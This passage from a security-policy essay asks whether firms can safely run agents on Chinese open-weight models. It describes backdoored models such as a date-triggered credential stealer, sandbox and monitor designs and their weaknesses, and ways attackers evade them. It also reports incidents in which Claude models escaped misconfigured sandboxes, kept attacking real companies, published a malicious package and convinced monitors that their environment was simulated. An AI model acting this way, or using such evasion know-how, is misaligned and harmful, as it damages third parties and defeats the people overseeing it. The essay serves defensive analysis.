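*Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, is probably the strongest statement of the national security case. One of its arguments doesn't depend on sabotage. It argues that wide use of Chinese models gives Chinese spies more openings "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", because the models have security weaknesses that anybody can exploit. It cites CAISI's finding that agents based on DeepSeek models were much easier to hijack.

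The version of this argument based on hijacking has better evidence, but it supports a different policy. Testers can measure how easily a model is hijacked, and CAISI later found that no public attack worked on GLM-5.2. A rule against easily hijacked models would exclude some Chinese and some American models, and a Chinese developer could comply by fixing the problem.

#### Switching off and replacing

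A company that discovers sabotage can stop the agent long before it finds a replacement. Shutting down Airbnb's support assistant would disrupt customer service, but the assistant would do no more damage. The time needed to replace a model therefore matters mainly to the argument about dependence. For sabotage, what matters is how long it takes to find every copy of the model, and companies don't always know which models they're running. Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 didn't mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, so a customer who heard about a backdoor in Kimi that day would have seen no reason to worry.

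Even quick removal might come too late. SilentCall uploads credentials during a single command, so an attack that begins on a chosen date could be over before anyone understands it.

### One trigger, many companies

This possibility is also the main reason a government might sensibly object to a risk that a company sensibly accepts. Suppose 10,000 American companies run agents on the same base model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous failure this year. The failures might be independent, with a bad configuration at one company and a hijacking at another. Alternatively, the only danger might be a shared backdoor, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it exists and is triggered at every company this year.

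With N companies and a probability p, both worlds have the same expected number of disasters, N × p = 10. The variances are very different:

- independent failures: N × p × (1 − p) ≈ 10
- one shared trigger: N² × p × (1 − p) ≈ 99,900

| This year | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of companies hit | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 316 |
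| Chance that no company is hit | under 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all 10,000 are hit | practically zero | 0.1% |

A company faces the same risk in both worlds, and it might even prefer the second, where nearly every year passes without an incident. The country can cope with ten disasters a year because there are enough specialists to help, customers can go elsewhere and insurers can pay. But it might not cope with ten thousand on the same morning, particularly if some of the companies run hospitals or power grids.

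Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whom Smalley quotes, predicts that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Some will, but even a company that weighed its own risks perfectly would leave out most of the national risk, because it would bear only a tiny share of the harm. A government is the natural party to take the rest into account.

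A shared trigger also has to reach every copy of the model. A date does so without any message from the attacker, as in SilentCall. Other triggers would have to be spread through a popular website, a software update or a mass email. Further training by the companies using the model would help to some extent, because it can weaken a backdoor. But a weakened backdoor triggered by a date would have another chance to activate with every command the agent ran that day.

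*Compositional Threat Analysis* examines the whole scenario, including attackers who plant the behavior after release in a shared plug-in or an agent's memory. Researchers had demonstrated each part separately, but a review of the evidence up to August 5, 2026 found no documented incident that combined them. The damage from such an attack would depend on what each agent could access, and an agent that can only draft text would do little harm on its own.

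Correlated risk applies to American models too. If half of America's companies ran on one closed American model, a rogue employee or a hacked update server could affect all of them within hours, without any planning before the model's release. DoorDash's mix of 25 families of Chinese models from several developers may be safer in this one respect than a single supplier of any nationality. Foreign governments differ from other attackers in motive. A country at war might gain from disabling ten thousand companies at once, while a thief, who wants to steal credentials unnoticed, would not.

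### Bans and their obstacles

The premises support some restriction but don't determine how broad it should be. Fedasiuk considers a complete ban unenforceable, because dozens of sites offer DeepSeek and Qwen for download, intermediaries can disguise the use of a Chinese service, and a ban broad enough to matter would catch thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to Chinese intelligence. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* adds that a ban can't recall the copies people already have.

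According to a reply to this kind of objection in Tech Policy Press, people mostly get large models from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on the computers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. The reply draws a comparison with gun control, which works reasonably well in many countries even though some criminals still have guns. The argument is persuasive for the biggest models, like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and won't fit on anything the firm owns, but much less so for a model that fits on a desktop graphics card. Still, a government that fears a national catastrophe cares most about large companies, which tend to obey the law, and may not need to catch every hobbyist.

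The US government also has no legal tool for controlling published weights, Cheung and Wang report. A January 2025 export rule would have covered the weights of advanced closed models but not published ones, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Officials have since suggested declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law exempts "informational materials". Federal judges used this exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, and defenders of open weights would surely invoke it too.

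The Commerce Department's power to restrict foreign information technology on security grounds is more promising. The department used it against Kaspersky and, in January 2025, against a whole category of products, connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian technology. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that the department could similarly bar American firms from hosting certain Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. It also suggests that courts and allies would be more likely to accept such a rule if the government had published its test results first.

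#### Where the rules stand

American companies can legally use Chinese models. As of November 18, 2026, US officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over the issue, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The administration was considering requiring companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, to discourage their use without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list limits what Americans may export to the company and does not forbid them to download its models.

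Most of the concrete measures concern government use or copying:

- The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries, with exceptions (MeriTalk). A narrower bill would keep DeepSeek off federal employees' devices. Neither had passed when Fedasiuk wrote in April 2026.
- Virginia, Texas and New York have their own bans on government use.
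- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026, the House Select Committee on China reports. It deals with copying.
- A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Governments outside the United States first acted against DeepSeek's app and online service. In early 2025, Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app, and Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek. These measures mostly addressed the concern about data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the rules in the EU, the United States, China and the UK, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

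China restricts models too. Any developer, foreign or domestic, must pass the government's content controls before offering a model to the Chinese public. The supply of Chinese weights may also shrink before any American ban takes effect. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, July 2026) described both governments as preparing to restrict open-weight models. China's Ministry of Commerce has met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models, and Chinese scholars have proposed letting companies publish basic models freely but requiring a security review for the best ones.

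#### Standards in place of a ban

Fedasiuk wants the government to set minimum security standards for any model that American cloud companies distribute, and to require services to disclose where they process users' data. He would bar federal contractors from using services that process data where a foreign adversary can reach it, but would not ban the models themselves. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every capable model, from any country, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it reaches the American market. It argues that a safety rule good enough for American models should be good enough for Chinese ones, and that calling only the foreign ones too risky is protectionism. The Atlantic Council also opposes bans and favors shared testing with European and other allies.

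Standards would help with several of the five worries. Testers can measure how easily outsiders can hijack a model or bypass its safeguards. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8% for comparable American models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation that models the company doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", though cloud customers may assume that somebody has already checked them.

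Standards can't protect against sabotage as well as some proposals claim. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists backdoors among the things that testers can measure and proposes to consider a model safe if it passes, which no existing test justifies. A model with a well-hidden backdoor could get a perfect score on every benchmark in the standard, and the certificate would then make people trust it more. Fedasiuk is more careful, conceding that no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor and that the aim should be to make attacks more expensive. CNAS recommends a classified program to attack Chinese models and look for weaknesses. Such a program could try triggers that only an intelligence agency would think of, but it would still have to search the 10¹⁵ phrases.

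The sabotage argument is strongest when it supports narrow restrictions based on what the agent controls. Letting an agent of doubtful origin operate a power grid because it passed a test makes little sense, but so does forbidding a design studio to generate web pages with it. The House chairmen's proposal reasonably draws the line at federal work and critical infrastructure, though *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that code written for a startup may later reach a defense contractor.

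### The same argument from outside the United States

The German or Indonesian government can make the same argument against American models that is made against Chinese ones. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the US government can compel American companies to hand over data, including data stored abroad. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how the NSA intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools. Most of the best American models are closed, so foreign users can't examine the weights, and the provider can cut off their access.

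Chinese scholars already see open weights as a security measure. Cheung and Wang summarize a paper by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who describe a foreign closed model as a black box that sends data abroad, allows no oversight and may stop working whenever its owner decides. A closed model from a domestic company would solve the data and oversight problems, but the company could still end the service. A bank or an army needs the weights to run the model offline and adapt it to secret data.

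CNAS would reply that China's ruling party tolerates no independent centers of power, whereas an American company can fight an order in court and its employees can talk to newspapers. This difference should lower anyone's estimate of the risk of secret sabotage by an American developer. It is less reassuring about the risk of being cut off, since a president can do that openly.

A country without a leading AI developer of its own therefore has to choose which risk to take. An American closed service exposes it to surveillance and interruption. A Chinese open-weight model run on the country's own servers largely avoids both, but might contain something harmful that nobody can find. Singapore's national AI program built a recent model on the Chinese model Qwen. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, partly to spare other countries this choice. An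 American open-weight model would protect against surveillance and interruption as well as a Chinese one does, but a suspicious government would still have to trust that the weights hid nothing.

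## Whether a sandbox makes origin irrelevant

Some security engineers would answer that nobody has to trust the weights. A user can put the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and credentials it can reach, and then assume the worst about the model. The argument has four steps:

1. A model only produces output, so it can do harm only through its output.
2. All of that output passes through software that the user controls.
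3. That software can limit the damage, whatever the output is.
4. So it doesn't matter who made the model.

If this is right, the firm doesn't have to identify the uploader, search 10¹⁵ phrases for a trigger or guess what the Chinese government might order. A rule that blocks uploads to unknown addresses works equally well against a planted backdoor, an accidental flaw from training and hidden instructions in a customer's document. The firm needs such rules anyway, because outsiders can hijack even an honest developer's model.

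NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* makes a detailed case for this approach. NVIDIA advises operators to treat the model, the harness, the tools and the agent's memory as possibly mistaken, compromised or hostile. Any of these can request an action, but only the runtime can authorize it. The runtime also holds the credentials, enforces the rules and keeps the records. NVIDIA makes a runtime of this kind, so it has a product to promote. But Pallakonda and colleagues drew a similar lesson from SilentCall, and want users to check each tool call instead of trusting each model.

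### What the controls do

Suppose again that the agent found the firm's deployment credentials in a settings file and posted them in a public bug report. Several controls could have prevented this or limited the harm.

The firm could have run the agent in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and copied only the project into it, leaving the settings file outside. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends virtual machines over ordinary containers. Containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let the agent's code take over the whole computer.

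NVIDIA also wants the operating system to enforce the rules, because a harness can check the command that starts the tests but can't control the programs that the tests start. Its mandatory rules include bans on writing outside the project folder and on changing the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. Those files can contain commands that other software later runs outside the sandbox.

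Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work computer. It recommends at least a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts created only for the agent, no sensitive data and a plan for rebuilding everything. Microsoft expects that an agent that browses the web and installs extensions will eventually process something malicious. Microsoft is also adding isolation for agents to Windows, with several options for different levels of risk, according to its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026).

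**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the permissions that its task requires. An agent that fixes login tests needs the code but not the deployment credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

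**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a thief can use what the agent leaks. A separate program, the credential broker, keeps the permanent password and gives the agent a token that works for one task and expires soon afterward. If the bug report had contained a token that expired after 15 minutes, anyone who found it the next morning couldn't have used it. Better still, the broker can add the credential to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the agent never has it.

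**A list of permitted network destinations** blocks every connection that isn't on it. This would have stopped SilentCall's upload to a stranger's storage account, but would have stopped the bug report only if the public bug tracker wasn't on the list.

**Approval of irreversible acts** lets a person stop the agent's most harmful actions, such as deleting records, before they happen. The six agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which acts need approval. NVIDIA adds that a person should approve each such act separately, because a permission given once for a good reason may later allow an attack. People may also read approval prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them.

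**A runtime monitor** checks each tool call before it runs. It can catch harmful calls that the other rules allow, such as submitting a bug report that contains a password.

Many agents lack even the simpler controls. NVIDIA's security testers spent six months attacking AI agents, and *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the ones they could exploit usually had the same problems: unauthorized people could give them instructions, their tools could run any code, nothing limited their outgoing connections, and they could read secrets in plain text. Where the network rules were strict, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. Sandboxing would therefore make many agents much more secure, whoever made their models.

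### Output that avoids the checks

The first premise is false for downloads that run code while they load. It holds if the firm uses safetensors files and the official chat template, and runs the model itself in an isolated environment with no internet access.

The second premise, that all output passes through the sandbox, holds only if the whole agent runs inside it, including everything the agent starts. NVIDIA found that many agents sandbox only their shell commands, while the tools that edit files, search or start plug-ins run outside.

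Some of the output also goes to people. The developer reads the agent's summary and may copy a suggested command into an unrestricted terminal. Information can also leave through the agent's messages. In some cases, network rules stopped NVIDIA's testers from sending credentials out, so they got the agent to reveal them in the chat through a series of reasonable-looking requests. This matters less if only the firm's own developers can talk to the agent, but it matters a great deal for a public support assistant.

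### The connections that a useful agent needs

The safest sandbox has no network connection and no secrets. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) argues that cutting off all network access makes an agent nearly useless, because it can't install software packages, read documentation or use online services. This is somewhat exaggerated for the firm, whose model runs locally. A developer could install the packages beforehand, and the agent could fix quite a few tests offline. But it couldn't read new bug reports or submit its changes, so someone would soon want to connect it.

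Every permitted connection can carry data out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An attacker can get it to put sensitive data in a plausible message, which the sandbox will let through. The firm's code-hosting service poses the same problem if the agent can post to a public project there, because a list of allowed destinations doesn't restrict what the agent sends to them.

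A connection the firm thinks it has closed may also be open. Haryati and Zychlinski, of the security company JFrog, built a trojaned model that got a secret out of a container whose ordinary network access they had cut.

### Sandboxes with holes

Even a leading AI laboratory's sandbox can be misconfigured. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside partner.

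The first of these incidents was in January, but neither company noticed the open connection until July, when OpenAI disclosed a similar problem and Anthropic searched its own records (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Two of the affected organizations hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration. Further checks found more misconfigurations in its own sandboxes. Models had used some of them, but had not compromised anything outside the sandboxes. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every test, keep access keys outside the environment, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.

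OpenAI's sandbox failed even though it was configured correctly. The models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped through a vulnerability in their test environment (Sherman, 2026).

These incidents are imperfect evidence about the firm's agent, because the models involved were among the most capable in the world, were working on hacking exercises, and ran without some of their usual safeguards. A compressed model on one workstation probably couldn't discover a new vulnerability. But it could still use a connection that somebody had left open, and a ten-person firm is more likely than Anthropic to leave one open.

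Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which supports the case for containment. But what happened after the isolation failed depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the target as a real company. A newer research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns from earlier points in the same test.

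The two factors can be multiplied:

chance of harm = (chance that the model attempts it) × (chance that the controls fail to stop it).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls fail 5% of the time. If a model from an honest developer has a 1% chance of attempting something seriously harmful this year, perhaps because somebody hijacks it, the chance of harm is 0.05%. If a backdoored model is certain to attempt it, the chance is 5%. The sandbox cuts the chance of harm 20-fold for both models, but the backdoored one is still 100 times as dangerous as the other. Origin would be irrelevant only if the controls were perfect or the possible harm were too small to care about.

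The second factor can depend on origin too. Somebody who plants a backdoor can first test attacks against common sandboxes and choose one that gets through. Accidental misbehavior hasn't been selected to get past a sandbox.

### Defenses that assume an honest model

Many defenses for agents are designed to stop outsiders, and work less well when the problem is in the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a good example because it is one of the stronger defenses against hijacking. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between a planning model, which decides what to do but never receives what the tools return, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted material but makes no decisions.

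Suppose the firm's agent used this design when a supposed customer sent the document with the hidden paragraph.

1. The planner reads the developer's request and decides to extract the requirements from the document, change the login page and run the tests.
2. The quarantined model reads the document, including the hidden instruction to post the deployment settings. It can return text, but it can't add a step to the plan.
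3. The agent carries out the original plan. The attacker may still have corrupted the requirements, but hasn't gained a new tool call.

This works only if the planner is honest. A backdoored planner could include the upload in the original plan, without any help from the document. SilentCall's trigger was a date in the agent's standing instructions, and a planner would presumably read those. (The split may also be awkward for a coding agent, which often has to change its plan after reading an error message.)

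CaMeL's policy checks could still help. *Operationalizing CaMeL* explains that CaMeL treats the model as a black box and checks each tool call against a policy, taking into account where the data came from. A policy against sending credentials to outside addresses would block the upload regardless of which model planned it. But it wouldn't prevent harm done through permitted actions, such as writing a flawed password check into a file that the agent is supposed to edit.

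Filters that look for malicious instructions are even less useful here. Haryati and Zychlinski point out that a model with malicious behavior in its weights doesn't need a malicious prompt, so the filter has nothing to detect.

Chu makes a more general claim. He divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model to the rules that govern it, and presents a theorem that a control at one layer has "zero detection power" against an attack at another. Taken literally, that can't be true of every backdoor, because researchers detected SilentCall, which is in the model's weights, by checking tool calls. The claim is more plausible for an attack that never shows up at the control's layer. For example, a network rule can't detect a missing line in a login check. Chu's survey also found seven combinations of layer and timescale with no published defense, and researchers had already documented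 attacks in three of them.

### A monitor that is usually wrong

A runtime monitor doesn't depend on an honest model in the same way, but it needs someone to deal with its alarms. Suppose the firm's ten developers each have an agent that makes 200 harmless tool calls a day, or 2,000 altogether. The recommended version of SilentCall's monitor wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls:

2,000 × 0.0173 = 34.6,

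or about 35 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, somebody would spend more than an hour a day on them.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested several versions, which would give the firm very different amounts of work.

| Version of the monitor | False-positive rate | False alarms in 2,000 harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 16.35% | 327 |
| An open model reviews suspicious and critical calls | 4.45% | 89 |
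| An open model reviews only critical calls | 1.73% | 35 |
| GPT-5-nano reviews only critical calls | 0.67% | 13 |

The second version does worse than the third because the reviewing model receives more harmless calls and wrongly flags some of them. The last version has the fewest false alarms, but the firm would have to send parts of its conversations to OpenAI, which it may have wanted to avoid by running a model locally.

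Over 250 working days, 35 false alarms a day add up to nearly 9,000. If the agents made one malicious call in that year and the monitor flagged it, the reviewer would have to recognize it among thousands of harmless ones. A reviewer who refused as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts (13.6%) would stop the attack only about one time in seven, though a reviewer who knows the monitor has flagged a call will probably be more careful than those testers were.

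The firm could block flagged calls automatically, without human review. This would block about 35 harmless steps a day, though the agents could sometimes find another way to do them. The firm could also rely less on the monitor by applying fixed rules first. If the network list already blocks uploads to unknown addresses, it doesn't matter much whether a tired reviewer would have approved one.

A monitor may also miss attacks unlike the one command in the SilentCall test, and Anthropic's tests on its own incidents suggest how. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterward also caught two, but the model's argument that its environment was simulated was so persuasive that they missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying. A monitor that reads the whole conversation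 may have more information about what the user wanted, but it also reads the model's justifications for its actions.

### Work that leaves the sandbox

The firm wants to use the agent's code outside the sandbox. A developer merges the new login page, and the firm installs it on customers' servers, where it runs with access to their data. The agent could have left out a check while making only legitimate tool calls, and an attacker could then log in months later, when the sandbox and the model may both be gone.

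The argument is weakest here, because no sandbox rule can determine whether a login page is correct. NVIDIA's guide to sandboxing explicitly excludes the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output, which the company considers the user's responsibility. That is a sensible limit for a guide to sandboxes, but the risks remain. For example, a sandbox would not stop a model from writing worse code for certain users. The evidence that some models do this is disputed, and nobody has shown that it was intentional.

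The agent's work can do harm before anyone merges it. A repository can contain settings that a developer's tools act on when the developer opens the project. If the agent has changed those settings, commands it added could run on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. This is one reason for NVIDIA's rule that the agent must never edit such files. The firm should also open the agent's proposals in an isolated environment first.

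In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had needed an open internet connection to publish the package, but after that, the restrictions on its own environment had no effect on what the code did elsewhere.

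Review and testing are the natural remedies, and the firm would need them for a human contractor too. They work well for mistakes that are obvious or that a test can detect, but less well for a subtle flaw in a change of several hundred lines, especially if the same agent wrote the tests. Having a different model review the code would help against a flaw that only one model tends to introduce, but two models built on the same base might miss the same flaws.

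### Three levels of access

How much a sandbox leaves exposed depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The ten-person firm could choose among three levels, which roughly follow the first three of NVIDIA's four proposed security profiles.

| Level | What the agent gets | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated | A disposable virtual machine, a copy of one non-sensitive project, no credentials and no internet | The copied code, and whoever runs or merges the results |
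| 2. Connected | The real repository, approved package sources, and a one-hour token that can propose changes but not merge them | The firm's source code, any secrets in it, and the developers and customers who run the agent's code |
| 3. Production | Everything at level 2, plus a short-lived token for one customer's server after a person approves the release | That customer's data and service, in addition to everything at level 2 |

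At level 1, a backdoor like SilentCall's would find no credentials and have nowhere to send data. If the agent ruined the virtual machine, the developer would delete it and start a new one. The remaining danger is in the agent's output. This danger is small if the developer reads a suggested fix and writes a new version by hand, but a developer who copies 500 lines into the real project without reading them has in effect moved the agent to level 2.

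At level 2, the same backdoor could steal the token, but the token would expire within an hour and couldn't be used to merge anything. The network list would block an upload to a stranger's storage account. The agent could still read all of the firm's code and leak it through a permitted service. It could also find passwords that a developer accidentally saved in the repository years ago, so the firm should find and replace these before giving the agent access. This level covers most of a coding agent's useful work and most of the risk from flawed code.

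At level 3, the agent can use the credentials without stealing them. A harmful command could delete the customer's records within seconds, so a token that expires in 15 minutes wouldn't prevent it. The person who approves the release sees a description of what the agent is about to do, and perhaps the code, but may not notice one harmful line. The firm could have an ordinary program carry out the approved release, so that the agent never controls the server directly. The agent then couldn't improvise commands on the server, but the program would still install whatever code the agent had written.

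The controls become stricter at each level, but the harm that remains possible also becomes worse. A stranger's fine-tune and an official model from a well-known company are nearly equally safe at level 1, but at level 3 the difference between them could determine whether a customer's data is lost.

### When containment is enough

A firm can rely on containment instead of knowing a model's origin when the agent can't reach anything valuable, the firm can discard the agent's environment, and someone can check the result without trusting the model.

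For example, the firm could ask the agent to find inputs that crash a copy of a public program. A developer can check each reported input by running the program on it in another disposable machine. A malicious model could waste the firm's time or withhold its best discoveries, but it couldn't easily pass off a harmless input as one that crashes the program, so the firm would have little reason to care who made the model.

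A sandbox can't replace knowledge of a model's origin when the agent's job requires access that could do serious harm, such as control of a customer's server, or when bad output is hard to recognize, as with code that handles passwords or encryption. In these cases the firm relies partly on the model itself, so anything that affects the likelihood of a backdoor is relevant, including who trained the model and who repackaged it.

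Origin can still matter even under NVIDIA's scheme, which bases its four profiles on the agent's authority, the possible harm and the likelihood of adversarial behavior. An operator has to estimate that likelihood, and when a model has no known misbehavior, its history is some of the best evidence available.

Official advice also asks for both. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* tells staff to check that the publisher is real and credible and that the files match the originals. It also tells them to treat the weights as untrusted code and run the first test without credentials or sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want outside components to come from trusted sources, along with limited permissions, isolation and human approval. For now, they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information,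 which would rule out level 3 for any model.

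## Deciding how much access to grant

The ten-person firm should start by writing down what the agent has to do. To fix bugs, it needs the code and the tests. It doesn't need the credentials for customers' servers, so the firm can withhold them without hindering the work. The firm can then work through six steps. The working times are rough guesses for a firm of this size.

| Step | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Working time |
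|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the lineage | Impostors and unidentifiable uploaders | Anything a known developer did | 2 hours |
| Verify the files | Tampering after release, and a swapped file later | Whatever the publisher put in | 1 hour |
| Inspect the chat template and loading code | Hidden instructions and scripts outside the weights | Backdoors in the weights | 1 hour |
| Test with the real tools and plausible triggers | Most backdoors with a trigger the firm thought of | Every other trigger | 16 hours |
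| Measure resistance to hijacking | A model that falls for well-known attacks | Attacks adapted to this model | 8 hours |
| Grant access in stages | Harm beyond each stage's limits | Harm within the limits, including flawed code | 16 hours, then daily work |

### The firm's model, step by step

The firm writes to the unknown uploader and gets no answer. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies in a joint paper to "establish provenance before behavior". Their reason is that tests show how a file behaves but not what it is. If a model has no signature, they want the company to record the model's integrity as an open risk.

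The firm could record the risk and carry on with the stranger's fine-tune, but a developer can make the firm's own compressed copy of Alibaba's base model in an afternoon. By switching, the firm would lose whatever the fine-tune added. To measure that loss, it can test both models on 100 old bugs in a disposable virtual machine. Suppose the stranger's version fixes 62 and the base model fixes 58. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the firm has no good reason to think the fine-tune is better, and drops it.

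Verifying the files is quick. Bassill, who writes about AI in security work, recommends choosing one version, recording its hash, keeping a copy in the company's own model store, and downloading again only after deciding to update. The firm also uses Alibaba's chat template and refuses any loading code.

Inspecting the weights may become practical for small firms. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits. Before compressing the model, the firm could ask such an agent to inspect the full-precision download. But a backdoor trained into the model would probably be spread over far more weights and look less odd. Newer designs also give attackers more places to hide a backdoor. Markovic describes BadEngram,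 in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor through small changes to a model's built-in memory.

For the behavioral test, the firm should run the agent in the harness it plans to use, with the same tools, fake credentials and no internet access. A test in a plain chat window could miss a backdoor that leaks credentials, because the model would have none to leak. The security company ProjectDiscovery recently hid a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. Markovic reports that when the researchers ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, it handed over the project's credentials after the trigger appeared.

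The developers then list plausible triggers: dates over the next few years, customers' names, the names of live servers, the words they use when preparing a release. How often they need to try each one depends on how reliably the backdoor fires. One run is nearly always enough for a backdoor like SilentCall. If further training has weakened the backdoor to a 7% success rate, a 95% chance of seeing it takes 42 runs, since 0.93⁴² is just under 5%. With 40 triggers, that makes

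40 × 42 = 1,680 runs,

or three and a half days of computer time at three minutes a run. The firm should repeat this if it ever trains the model further. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) can lead to malicious code running on the user's machine.

Next, the firm tries the published hijacking attacks on both its compressed copy and the full-precision original. It should do this even if the model is good at programming, since more capable models aren't reliably harder to hijack.

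Finally, the firm gives the agent access in stages, beginning with the isolated virtual machine (level 1). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this approach, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or revoke access. They also recommend reducing an agent's permissions automatically when it does something unexpected. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the directorate wants autonomy to increase only as "confidence and assurance measures mature".

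A record of safe operation is useful evidence about accidents, which happen at some rate in ordinary work, but poor evidence about whether the model has a backdoor. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that it has one, and a 50% chance that the backdoor's trigger comes up in any given year. A year without incident lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about 0.05%, assuming the firm would have noticed an incident. If the trigger is a date three years away, that year provides no evidence. An attacker may also prefer to wait until the firm gives the agent more access.

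The firm should move up a level only if it could tolerate the damage a hostile model could do at that level. By this standard it can reach level 2, where the agent works on the real repository and proposes changes that it can't merge. It shouldn't go to level 3. An ordinary program can install the approved releases on customers' servers.

### What a hidden behavior would cost on average

The firm can estimate its expected loss from a hidden behavior over a year as a product of four factors:

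chance of a hidden behavior × chance its trigger occurs × chance nothing stops the act × damage within reach.

Each chance assumes that the earlier events have happened. With purely illustrative figures, the results are:

- full access: 0.001 × 0.5 × 1 × $2,000,000 = $1,000
- confined: 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $10

Confinement cuts the loss 100-fold, because the controls stop nine acts in ten and the agent can reach only a tenth as much.

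The $1,000 is an average: the firm has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $2 million and otherwise loses nothing. A ten-person firm might not survive a $2 million loss, so it should be willing to pay somewhat more than $1,000 to avoid the risk.

The six steps take 44 hours, or $4,400 at $100 an hour. A test that catches half of backdoors saves the firm $500 a year if the agent has full access, but only $5 if the agent is confined. On these numbers, a small firm that confines its agent has little reason to spend days looking for triggers.

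Confinement pays for itself mostly by limiting the damage from hijacking. Suppose an outsider has a 2% chance each year of getting the agent to attempt something seriously harmful. The expected annual loss is then 0.02 × 1 × $2,000,000 = $40,000 with full access and 0.02 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $400 when confined. The firm would still save money if someone spent 70 minutes every working day on a monitor's false alarms, which would cost about $29,000 a year.

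The chance of a hidden behavior is by far the least certain factor, because nobody knows how common backdoored models are. If it were 1 in 100, the expected loss with full access would be $10,000, and if it were one in a million, it would be $1. The firm can estimate the damage from its contracts and backups, and it can measure how well the controls work by having a script attempt 50 disguised uploads from inside the sandbox. The chance of the trigger occurring is also hard to guess, but it can't exceed 1, so a guess of 0.5 is too low by a factor of two at most.

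The calculation treats the factors as if nobody were choosing them, and a targeted attacker does choose them. Somebody who wants to get into this particular firm will pick a trigger that they can send in an email, and an act that gets through common sandboxes. With those changes the confined loss becomes

0.001 × 1 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $160,

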